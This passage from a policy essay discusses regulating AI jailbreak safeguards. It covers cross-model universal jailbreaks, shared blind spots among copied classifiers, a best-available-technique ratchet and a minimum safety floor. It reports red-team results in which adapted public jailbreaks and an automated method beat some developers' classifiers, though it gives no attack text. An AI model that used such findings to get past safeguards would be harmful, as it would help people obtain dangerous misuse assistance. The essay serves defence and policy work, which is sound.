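Some attacks work on more than one developer's models. Of the 500 handmade attacks that Timm and colleagues ran against each model, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because those figures add up to 616, at least 116 attacks beat both models, though not necessarily in the same field. The testers hadn't tailored the attacks to either model. They had mostly adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording but not the underlying idea.

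There is less evidence for well-defended models. None of those 500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute's automated method beat both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, but the institute ran it separately against each and got a different jailbreak each time. Neither study shows a single jailbreak that defeats both developers' safeguards.

Copying could change that, because if B and C build their classifiers from A's training data and written policies, they will probably also copy some of A's blind spots. A duty on performance may not prevent this. It lets each developer choose its own method, but developers will tend to choose the cheapest one that has already passed the test. They read the same papers, hire from the same small group of specialists and can buy training data from the same suppliers. Google and Anthropic arrived at rather similar systems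 without any rule requiring it. A common test adds to the problem, because every developer will work hardest on the kinds of attack in the test.

Copying is less harmful than it first appears, however, because an attacker needs only one model. Suppose each of three equally capable models has a 10 percent chance of a serious break in a given year:

| | Chance that at least one breaks | Chance that all three break |
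|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated safeguards | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| One safeguard that all three copied | 10% | 10% |

An attacker who can choose freely among three models is more likely to find a weak safeguard if their safeguards are unrelated than if they share one. But unrelated safeguards also help the regulator after a break. If only one model fails, the regulator can take it off sale while customers move to the other two, and can use those two as examples of working safeguards. If all three fail together, it must either leave them all on sale or close the market.

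Variety therefore helps most inside each product, where an attacker has to get past every layer. *Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends detectors that rely on unrelated signals, and the UK institute advises against any defence with a single point of failure. A regulator could test for this by switching off a developer's best layer and measuring how much the others still catch. A and B might both let through 2 percent with every layer running. But if A lets through 10 percent without its main classifier and B lets through 60 percent without its own, A is much more likely to withstand a new attack.

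Developers also need to hear quickly about jailbreaks of each other's models, because the same jailbreak can work on several. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring system from a bug-bounty programme, bases a quarter of a jailbreak's severity score on the share of developers it affects. According to Gleave, Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, but most developers have no programme that accepts such reports. Under a BAT rule, the regulator could share every confirmed jailbreak with all developers in confidence and start the repair deadline for each developer whose model is vulnerable to it.

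### Best available can be too weak or too strict

Even an unbroken safeguard may not be good enough. FAR.AI says a model can meet its Minimal Standard without being secure, partly because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks. The danger can also grow while a safeguard's performance stays the same. If A's next model is far more useful to someone making a pathogen, letting through 2 percent of attacks is more dangerous than before, even if A still leads the industry. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreement on how safeguards should strengthen as models become more capable.

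The same 2 percent could be needlessly strict for a weak model that gives attackers almost no help. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5. The company aims to stop people from using the model to find flaws that other widely available models can't find. It considers easier discoveries low-risk, but still blocks many of them as a precaution.

A ratchet can't correct either error by itself, because it compares developers' safeguards with one another and leaves out the harm each model could do. The regulator needs to judge that harm separately, both to exempt weak models and to stop the sale of dangerous ones.

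### Should a minimum level of safety sit beneath the ratchet?

American water law already works this way. OpenJurist's *33 USC 1311* requires a plant to meet both the limit based on technology and "any more stringent limitation" needed to meet water quality standards, so even a plant with the best equipment in the country may have to do more if its river is too dirty. The permit writer calculates both limits and sets a final limit that satisfies both.

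For AI models, the two tests would combine like this:

| | Meets the minimum | Falls below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the best available | Stays on sale | Vetted users only, or no release |
| Behind the best available | Stays on sale, with a deadline to catch up | Vetted users only, or no release |

The minimum would also determine whether A's model can stay on sale during a repair. If the model still meets the minimum with 30 percent of attacks getting through, it can stay on sale until the deadline. If it doesn't, A has to restrict access the same day, even if every competitor's model also falls short.

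Setting the minimum is the hard part. A river's standard can be a limit in milligrams per litre, but nobody has an equivalent number for the risk that a model helps someone start an epidemic. The minimum also can't be perfect resistance to jailbreaks, because that would keep every model off the market.

Anthropic's policy suggests a more workable form, though only as a recommendation for the industry. Once a model could significantly help people with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once a model could replace the few experts able to design new weapons, the argument should also cover well-funded teams with trained scientists.

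The UK institute's February result shows how these two levels would differ. Specialists broke Anthropic's classifiers after months of work, but the company had designed them to stop less skilled people. The classifiers might still have met the minimum for the less capable model, provided that nobody published a ready-made version of the attack. They probably would not have met the minimum for the more capable model, because a well-funded team could hire its own specialists.

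"A strong argument" is vague, and developers would find their own arguments strong. Anthropic accepts that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Under a BAT rule, the regulator could make both decisions with evidence from the testers it already uses.

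Anthropic encountered a second difficulty with its earlier policy, which promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. This objection mostly doesn't apply within a country whose law covers every developer selling there, but it still applies to models that people can download from abroad. A government that keeps its own companies' models off the market while a foreign equivalent circulates freely will come under heavy pressure to relent.

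A minimum is therefore worth adding, but only for the few kinds of misuse that could kill large numbers of people or disable essential services. In those cases, the regulator can justify withdrawing a product even if its safeguards are as good as any competitor's. For less severe harms, such as help with ordinary malware, the ratchet and the repair deadlines are probably enough, because a mistake would do less damage and developers could correct it later.
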